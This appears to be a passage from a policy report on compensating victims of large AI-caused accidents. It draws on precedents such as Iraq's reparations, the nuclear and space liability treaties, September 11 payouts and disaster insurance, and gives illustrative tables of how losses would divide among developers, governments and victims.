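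Malawi's government could bring a claim of its own. In 1949, after British warships hit mines off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Malawi would have to show that officials in Washington knew of the danger and did too little about it. It would probably also need American consent, since the United States, like China, does not accept the court's general jurisdiction. Winning might not help much. In the Albanian case, the court awarded Britain £844,000, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

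American compensation schemes mostly exclude losses abroad. The terrorism insurance programme covers damage in the United States, with a few exceptions. The September 11 fund paid the families of foreign citizens, but only because the victims had been at the crash sites.

Malawians could still sue the developer in the United States, but an American judge can send a case abroad if a foreign court seems more suitable. After a gas leak at an Indian plant majority-owned by Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, American judges sent the lawsuits to India. The Indian government, which had sought more than $3 billion, settled in 1989 for $470 million.

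If the victims won at home instead, they would have to collect from a company with few assets in Malawi. Most American states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the trial was fair, but the company can contest enforcement. Ecuadorian villagers won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron over oil pollution. In 2014 an American judge ruled that their lawyers had obtained it by fraud, and the villagers have collected nothing.

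Foreign claims could also reduce what Americans receive. In the earlier bankruptcy example, American victims collected about $33 billion of the $100 billion a developer owed them. If foreign victims claimed another $200 billion, each creditor would get about 22 cents on the dollar, and the Americans would collect only $22 billion. Congress would be tempted to give American victims priority over foreign ones.

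No treaty specifies who pays for cross-border harm from AI. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability but never adopted it, as Tran notes.

### Why Iraq paid

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council set up the UN Compensation Commission. It received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. It approved around 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15% of the amount claimed, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022).

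The money came from Iraq's oil sales. The commission's share fell from 30% at the start to 3% by the end, Rudaw reported. For years Iraq could not easily withhold the money, because the UN supervised the sales and buyers paid into a UN account under the Oil-for-Food programme, which ended in 2003. Oil sold under that programme and later arrangements supplied the vast majority of the first $24.3 billion, according to UN News' *Nearly $1 billion paid out by UN reparations panel*. Iraq suspended payments from October 2014 to April 2018, while it was fighting Islamic State.

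The last payment arrived in January 2022, but most individuals did not wait three decades. The commission put them ahead of companies and governments and paid fixed sums, starting at $2,500, to people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait. The payments in the final years went to Kuwait's state oil company, which had been awarded $14.7 billion (The New Arab, *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq*).

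Iraq paid because it had lost a war and outsiders controlled its main source of income. Victims of an American or Chinese AI system could not count on similar compensation, since either country could use its Security Council veto to block a commission that billed it.

Weaker pressure has also worked. Libya agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million to the family of each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, because it wanted relief from sanctions. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States eventually paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting liability. The difference in payments had a lot to do with which government could put pressure on the other.

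### Treaties for reactors and satellites

The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union paid foreign states nothing. It had not joined either of the two treaties on nuclear liability. It had also never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* cites this as one reason legal experts were pessimistic about compensation. European governments never brought formal claims.

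After Chernobyl, some victims got money from their own government. German law lets people claim from the German state if a foreign reactor harms them and neither its operator nor its government pays, and about 300,000 people did so after the accident. A rich country could easily pass a similar law for AI. A poor country such as Malawi could also pass one but would struggle to fund it.

The nuclear treaties are more generous to foreigners. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, makes the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and sends all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. According to Tran, its cover consists of at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's state and €300 million from the member states jointly. The total of €1.5 billion (about $1.7 billion) is around 2% of what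 Tepco expects to pay for Fukushima.

A newer treaty, whose members include the United States and Japan, reserves half of its joint fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened. A similar rule would be valuable in an AI treaty, because a government under pressure at home will otherwise spend the money there. But the existing treaty's whole fund would currently come to little more than $100 million.

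The nuclear treaties also leave open who pays once the money runs out. Suttenberg (2016) imagines an accident at a privately owned French plant that contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. If the operator could not afford the clean-up, France would probably pay for its own land, but the treaties are much less clear about who would pay for Germany's.

Governments accepted far more responsibility for satellites. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was careful and a private company owned the object. The United States therefore makes launch companies buy insurance against such claims, up to $500 million. If an AI treaty copied this rule, Malawi could claim compensation directly from the US government, which would then have a strong reason to make developers buy insurance.

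The convention has had one real test. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed slightly over C$6 million. *After the Fall*, a paper in the McGill Law Journal, calls this claim modest because it left out interest and the wages Canada would have paid its staff anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", according to the text in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*. The Soviet Union did not expressly accept legal liability.

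Canada had several advantages. The Soviet Union had already signed the treaty, and nobody else could have owned the debris. The sum was also small for a superpower. A government might well pay C$3 million to avoid a quarrel but refuse to pay $100 billion under the same rule.

### Ukraine's claims

Ukraine has the opposite problem from Canada's, with a large and growing number of claims and no agreed source of money to pay them. In April 2024, the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, began accepting claims to its register of damage from Russia's invasion. The register had received 210,000 claims by November 2026, according to Cunningham (2026), in *Ukrainians counting the cost of war*.

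The register only records claims. A separate commission in The Hague will decide what each is worth, once 25 states or regional organisations have ratified its founding treaty and promised enough money for it to start work. By October 6, 2026, ten states and the EU had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026). Someone must then create a fund to pay the awards. Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* explains that member states do not have to contribute to the fund, and that the treaty's drafters deliberately left out Russia's frozen assets.

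Russia's frozen assets are the obvious source of money for Ukraine. EU countries hold about €210 billion of them, and rebuilding Ukraine would cost an estimated €500 billion. In August four EU countries renewed their push to use the assets (Euronews, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). But in November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that raising the subject in talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026).

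The EU is lending Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 instead, and the European Commission has proposed another €45 billion. This money supports Ukraine's defence and budget and does not settle anyone's claim. On December 2 Russia said it would pay no reparations. The EU says it will keep the Russian assets frozen until Russia pays and reserves the right to use them if Russia refuses, according to h.ua's *Росія відмовилася платити Україні репарації* (2026).

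If European governments hesitate to spend the frozen money of a country that invaded their neighbour, they would probably hesitate longer to seize an American developer's data centres over a software defect. The register is still worth copying because it is cheap, needs no cooperation from the state responsible, and preserves evidence that people would otherwise lose while governments argue.

### What a poor country could raise

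Without a foreign payer, Malawi would have to raise the $1.2 billion itself. It could not borrow on the scale that Spain or the United States could, so it would turn first to insurance, international lenders and donors.

Groups of countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific buy disaster insurance together. The policies pay quickly because payouts depend on measurements such as wind speed or rainfall, not on an assessment of each loss. The African scheme paid Malawi about $14 million after a drought in 2022. After an earlier drought, the scheme's model initially estimated that too few people were affected to justify any payment, although the government had declared a national disaster. The insurer later revised the model and paid $8 million.

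Even generous cover of this kind would pay for only a small part of a very large loss. Hurricane Melissa did about $8.8 billion of damage to Jamaica in 2025, or 41% of the country's annual output. Jamaica collected roughly $240 million from its regional insurance and a catastrophe bond, under 3% of the damage. Neither would pay out for an AI failure, which produces no wind or rain. Insurers could write a policy that paid out when, say, half of a country's mobile payments failed for three days, but someone would have to pay the premiums.

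The IMF can lend quickly in an emergency, without the long list of reforms it usually requires. Malawi borrowed $88 million this way in 2022. The World Bank lets countries redirect up to 10% of the loans they have agreed but not yet drawn. The table uses an assumed figure of $1.5 billion for Malawi's undrawn loans.

| Source | Amount | Share of a $1.2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regional insurance, if it paid as in 2022 | $14 million | 1% |
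| IMF emergency loan, as in 2022 | $88 million | 7% |
| Redirected World Bank money | $150 million | 13% |
| Everything else | $948 million | 79% |

Most of this money is debt, so Malawian taxpayers would be paying for their own compensation over time. The redirected money would also leave less for roads or schools.

Aid would have to fill much of the gap. Malawi has received aid worth around a tenth of its income in recent years, but most of it already pays for things like clinics and food. The United States, long the largest donor, closed its aid agency in 2025. If the same defect had also hit the donor countries, they would have their own victims to look after.

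Taxing the AI industry locally would barely help. If developers earned $50 million a year in Malawi and Malawi's government took 30%, the share the UN first took from Iraq's oil sales, the government would need 80 years to raise $1.2 billion.

### Proposals for cross-border compensation

Tran surveys the schemes that an international system for AI could borrow from and concludes that none of them is a complete answer. One model Tran suggests considering is the layered nuclear one, in which private insurers pay first, then national funds, then a group of states. Tran does not propose a particular design, because the politics look so unfavourable. The table shows how much of each of the four illustrative losses the Paris Convention's amounts would cover if the loss fell abroad, and how much a sum as large as Iraq's payments would cover.

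| Illustrative loss | Covered by $1.7 billion, as under the Paris Convention | Covered by $52.4 billion, as from Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 17% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 52% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | 0.5% |

For smaller harms, Tran points to the no-fault scheme for people in poorer countries who had serious reactions to Covid-19 vaccines supplied through the international programme Covax. Claimants did not have to sue, which mattered most in countries with weak courts. The payment for a death was about 12 times the country's yearly output per person, or roughly $7,000 in Malawi, compared with an average of $2.08 million from the first September 11 fund.

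Tran reports that many scholars like the idea of paying victims without proof of fault, but far fewer want states to provide all the money. Vaccination protects everyone, whereas AI is mainly a commercial product, so critics' objection that a backstop subsidises AI companies applies here too. Governments might also relax their rules to attract developers if other countries shared the cost of an accident. Tran sees a better case for public money when a government deploys the AI system itself or works closely with its developer.

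These are good objections to a fund financed by taxpayers, but they are much weaker against one financed by developers. A levy of 1% on the leading developers' assumed revenue of $150 billion would raise $1.5 billion a year, enough to cover Malawi's loss in about ten months. Compensating poor countries costs little in dollars because their incomes are so low. But the levy would fall far short if one defect hit all low-income countries together. They produce roughly $600 billion a year in total, so a loss of 10% would be $60 billion, or 40 years of levy revenue.

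Any such treaty would also have to say which company is liable. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large one, but several companies may share responsibility for an AI product, and Tran doubts that a treaty could sensibly make one of them liable for everything. A local start-up that had adapted the model could not pay the victims, while the developer would have more money but would be liable for changes it did not know about.

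High minimum amounts of insurance, like those in the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, could keep poor countries with few insurers out of a treaty. The Vienna Convention, also on nuclear liability, lets each state set its own amounts, which makes joining easier but means victims' compensation depends on where the accident happens. Countries with little AI industry may refuse to share the cost of accidents caused by countries with a lot of it.

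The largest obstacle is that the United States and China would have to agree to pay for harm abroad while competing with each other in AI. Tran expects that rivalry to make a liability treaty hard to negotiate, and it gives both governments a reason not to compensate foreign victims. Smaller countries have some leverage if they act together. The EU could bar developers from selling there unless they paid into a fund for foreign victims, but this would protect people outside Europe only if Europeans were willing to risk losing access to the best models.

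## Who bears the loss that nobody covers

The best record of how a very large loss divides among payers comes from the September 11 attacks. In *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern of the research organisation RAND traced $38.1 billion of payments to victims. Insurers paid 51% of it, government 42% and charities 7%. Nobody had yet collected anything from a lawsuit.

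| Group | Received | Share of total | Largest payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $23.3 billion | 61% | Insurers |
| Civilians killed or seriously injured | $8.7 billion | 23% | Government |
| Emergency workers killed or seriously injured | $1.9 billion | 5% | Government |
| Workers who lost income | $1.7 billion | 4% | Government |
| Residents of Lower Manhattan | $0.9 billion | 2% | Insurers |
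| People exposed to dust and smoke | $0.7 billion | 2% | Government |
| People with psychological injuries | $0.2 billion | 0.6% | Government |

(The other $0.65 billion was charity that the researchers could not assign to a group.)

Businesses received the most because they had bought the most insurance. Insurers paid them $10.5 billion for interrupted business, the largest category, according to Insurance Journal's *Study* (2004). Even so, insurance covered only roughly $7.5 billion of the about $16 billion in property damage that businesses in New York City suffered. Small firms did worst because many had little or no insurance for lost income.

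Public sympathy also affected the split. Counting charity, the family of a dead firefighter or police officer probably received $1.1 million more than a civilian's family with a similar economic loss. Many of the people RAND interviewed thought ordinary workers and small businesses had done worst.

### How much insurers pay after natural disasters

According to Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), insurers covered 49% of the $220 billion lost to natural disasters worldwide in 2025, the highest share the reinsurer has recorded. Swiss Re's *First-half 2026 insured natural catastrophe losses* (2026) puts the share at about 42% for the following six months, against a 30-year average of 33%. Beinsure's *Global insured catastrophe losses reach $91 bn during 9M 2026* (2026) reports that the broker Aon counted $91 billion of insured losses out of $204 billion in the first nine months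 of 2026, or 45%.

A high insured share of losses can mean only that disasters struck places where people buy insurance. Fires and storms in the United States caused most of the 2025 losses. In June 2026, two earthquakes in Venezuela killed more than 5,000 people and did about $20 billion of damage, and Swiss Re expects insurers to pay very little of it. In emerging economies, 80% to 90% of disaster losses are uninsured. Rich countries have gaps too. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually*, which relies on the company's own models, puts the insured share of Europe's expected losses at only 22%.

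These percentages also exclude deaths, because they measure property damage and the business losses that follow from it. Swiss Re estimates that a heatwave in June 2026 killed more than 20,000 Europeans. Valuing those deaths and the Venezuelan ones at $13 million each would add about $325 billion to the half-year's $100 billion of losses and cut the insured share from 42% to about 10%, not counting any life insurance payouts. Deaths make up about two-thirds of the two largest illustrative AI losses, so 10% is probably the better guide to those. The CrowdStrike failure is a closer comparison for an outage, and insurers may have paid as little as 7% of its losses.

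### Which households recover

A household's chance of recovering depends heavily on what it had before the loss. Only 59% of low-income households had enough savings to cover an unexpected $500 when one storm hit, according to JPMorganChase's *Targeting disaster relief*.

The most careful evidence that disaster aid does not close that gap comes from Houston. In *Let the Rich Be Flooded*, Billings, Gallagher and Ricketts (2021) studied Hurricane Harvey, which flooded a quarter or more of the metropolitan area in 2017. Flood maps predicted the flooding so poorly that, among similar neighbourhoods, it was almost random which ones flooded, so the study could fairly compare those that flooded with those that didn't.

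The main federal help for flooded households was a loan of up to $240,000, usually at 1.75% interest. The government lent only to people who seemed able to repay. Homeowners in financially weak neighbourhoods were 60% less likely to get a loan and slightly less likely to get a cash grant, although grants are meant for people who cannot get help elsewhere.

Outside the official floodplain, where few people had flood insurance, heavy flooding raised the bankruptcy rate in financially weak neighbourhoods by 39% compared with similar dry ones. Flooded residents with the best access to loans fell behind on their debts less often than similar people whose homes stayed dry. Averaged over everyone, flooding seemed to have almost no effect on bankruptcy, which helps explain why earlier research was reassuring. Inside the floodplain, where mortgage lenders require flood insurance, flooding had no significant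 effect on either group.

Howell and Elliott (2019), in *Damages Done*, followed 3,408 women across the country, one per household, from 1999 to 2013 and compared changes in their wealth with the disaster damage in their counties. In their model, white residents gained $26,000 in wealth in counties with almost no damage and about $126,000 in counties with $10 billion of damage. Black residents gained $19,000 in counties with almost no damage and lost $27,000 in those with $10 billion.

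The wealth gap between white and black residents was wider in counties that received more federal aid. At the same level of damage, white residents ended up $55,000 richer in counties that received $900 million than in counties that received $1,000, while black residents ended up $82,000 poorer. Howell and Elliott think that aid mostly restores property, so owners benefit while tenants face higher rents and lost jobs. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the Houston study's. They knew how much aid each county received but not who got it, and the counties that received the most aid may have differed in other ways that hurt poorer residents.

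The pattern continued after Hurricane Helene in 2024. The richest homeowners in some North Carolina counties received two to three times as much federal housing aid as poorer ones, according to SEJ's *Arduous and Unequal*, a summary of a news investigation. Part of the difference may be because more expensive houses cost more to repair.

An AI disaster could make this worse, because much of the usual aid is for damaged homes. A federal review council has proposed limiting household aid to people whose homes are destroyed or uninhabitable, according to the *FEMA Review Council Report* by the advocacy group Texas Appleseed. Under that limit, a cook who lost three weeks' pay when card payments failed, but whose home was intact, would not qualify. Loans would not help much either. After September 11, many small firms did not want to borrow against the owner's personal property when they did not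 know whether their customers would return.

### Taxpayers, savers and customers

When the state compensates victims, other people eventually have less to spend. If Congress raised income tax to pay for it, rich households would bear most of the cost, since the top tenth of American earners pay roughly 70% of federal income tax and the bottom half pay about 3%. A tax on consumption would take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. Borrowing moves some of the cost to people who are now children, and lets Congress decide later which tax to use.

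Inflation affects even people who pay little tax. Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, compared 37 countries and estimated that unexpected inflation covered about 80% of extra pandemic spending by reducing the real value of government debt. Current or future tax increases and spending cuts covered the rest. The estimate relies on a disputed theory that government finances drive the price level, and energy prices also rose sharply then, so the 80% may well be too high.

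Unexpected inflation can shift a large loss to bondholders because the federal debt is so large. An unexpected 2.5% rise in prices would cut the real value of the $32.1 trillion debt by nearly $800 billion, before counting the higher interest that lenders would then demand on new bonds. Foreign investors hold roughly 30% of that debt, so they would bear part of the cost of compensating American victims.

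The euro area's inflation in 2021-22 gives a good idea of who would pay the rest. In *The unequal impact of the 2021-22 inflation surge on euro area households*, Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues (2024) estimated that the typical household lost about 4% of a year's disposable income. Middle-income retirees lost 11%, because they held savings in cash and deposits. About 30% of households gained, mostly younger ones with mortgages, whose debts shrank in real terms. Governments gained too (Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues, *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?*). Energy and food prices drove much of this inflation, so these figures describe who loses when prices jump, whatever the cause.

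If the state recovered its money through a levy on AI developers, the companies would try to pass it on. In a competitive market, economists estimate the part that customers pay as:

Customers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Customers' share of the levy depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase what they sell when the price rises by 1%, and demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut what they buy. If supply elasticity were 3 and demand elasticity were 1, customers would pay 75% of the levy, or $9.2 billion of the $12.3 billion a year needed to repay $100 billion over ten years. If customers could easily switch to open-weight models, so that demand elasticity was 9, they would pay 25%.

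Nobody has good figures for how much of a levy AI developers would pass on to their customers, but drivers usually pay nearly all of a rise in fuel tax, and Japanese households are paying for the Fukushima disaster through their electricity bills. Many of the developers' customers are businesses, which would raise their own prices, so some victims would help pay for their own compensation. Congress could put more of the cost on shareholders by basing the levy on sales made before the disaster. A company could not reduce that bill by selling less, so the levy would give it no new reason to raise prices.

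Governments can also pay for a loss by cutting other spending. Britain relied mainly on spending cuts to reduce its deficit after the 2008 banking crisis. From 2010 to 2024, core funding per person fell by roughly a quarter for English councils in the most deprived areas and by roughly a tenth in the least deprived, because poorer councils had depended more on government grants. Libraries and youth clubs closed, and estimates of what the bank rescues cost do not include those losses.

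### Harms that schemes leave out

Businesses that lose customers without physical damage are usually the largest group with no claim. Ordinary business interruption insurance requires physical damage to property, so American courts rejected most claims from restaurants that closed during the pandemic. A restaurant that could not take payments because of a faulty AI model would face the same argument unless it had cyber cover.

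About $210 million went towards psychological injury after September 11, less than 1% of the total that RAND traced. Most of this paid for counselling and other treatment, and none of the mental-health programmes compensated people for their suffering. The potential cost gives legislators an obvious reason to exclude such compensation. If 1% of Americans qualified after a frightening disaster and each received $20,000, the total would be about $68 billion, nearly ten times what the first September 11 fund paid for all the dead and injured.

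Officials drawing up a compensation scheme can easily miss illnesses that appear late. In 2004, RAND counted only $660 million in payments to people harmed by the dust and smoke from the September 11 attacks, and warned that nobody knew who would pay for future illness. The reopened federal victims' fund has since awarded $18.38 billion, 28 times as much. Adding that to RAND's figures raises the government's share of all payments from 42% to about 60%. If Congress had not reopened the fund, the sick, their families and their health insurers would have borne that cost.

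Ordinary welfare leaves out some workers. After September 11, people who kept their jobs but had their hours cut could not claim unemployment benefits. Undocumented immigrants could not claim them either, although the victims' fund accepted claims from their families. Charities spent more than half a billion dollars on workers, partly to help those left out.

During the pandemic, New York created a $2.1 billion fund for workers who could not get federal aid. It paid up to $15,600 each to about 130,000 people and ran out of money within about two months. Workers paid in cash often have the hardest time proving what they earned, whatever their immigration status. Most national schemes exclude victims in other countries entirely.

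### Dividing the four losses

The next table combines the earlier estimates for an AI accident in the United States. It assumes that:

- The developer at fault has $131 billion in cash, as Anthropic did, and $300 million of insurance. A court holds it liable for the whole loss, and no contract limits what it owes.
- In the three larger losses it goes bankrupt, and its suppliers claim $300 billion alongside the victims.
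- Four other developers contribute up to $16 billion between them through an industry pool, which does not exist yet.
- The government pays each bereaved family $2.08 million, the first September 11 fund's average award, on top of anything they get from the company. It pays nothing for injuries, property or lost income.
- Victims have no insurance of their own.

| Illustrative loss | Developer and its insurers | Other developers | Government | Victims |
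|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 billion | 33% | 16% | 6% | 45% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 2% | 10% | 78% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 0.2% | 10% | 88% |

The last assumption overstates the victims' share, since some would have property, health or life insurance. But private insurers would struggle to pay more than about $50 billion, which is 5% of the $1 trillion loss and 0.5% of the largest loss.

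Here is how the victims' share changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% | 78% | 88% |
| The developer has only $5 billion | 0% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Other developers pay nothing | 0% | 61% | 80% | 88% |
| No developer is liable, so neither the company nor the pool pays | 100% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
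| The government pays nothing | 0% | 51% | 88% | 99% |
| The government pays everything left over | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each death counts as $2.08 million instead of $13 million | 0% | 31% | 56% | 74% |

Liability matters most in the two smaller losses. If an attacker misused the model and no court held the developer liable, victims of the $10 billion loss would get nothing instead of full compensation. In the two larger losses, no company has enough money for the verdict to matter much, and compensation depends far more on what the government decides to pay than on anything else. The industry pool matters much only for losses of around $100 billion.

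The victims' share of the loss also depends on the value placed on each death, because most of the uncovered part of the $1 trillion loss is the value of lives rather than financial loss. But victims still bear more than half of the loss if each death is counted at $2.08 million.

If the government paid the uncovered part of the $1 trillion loss, it would spend about $880 billion. Borrowing that at 4% and repaying it over 30 years would cost about $51 billion a year, or $380 per American household if shared equally. Under the rules in the first table, a family that lost one person would receive about $3.4 million from the company and the government together, and a business that lost $1 million would receive a little over $100,000.
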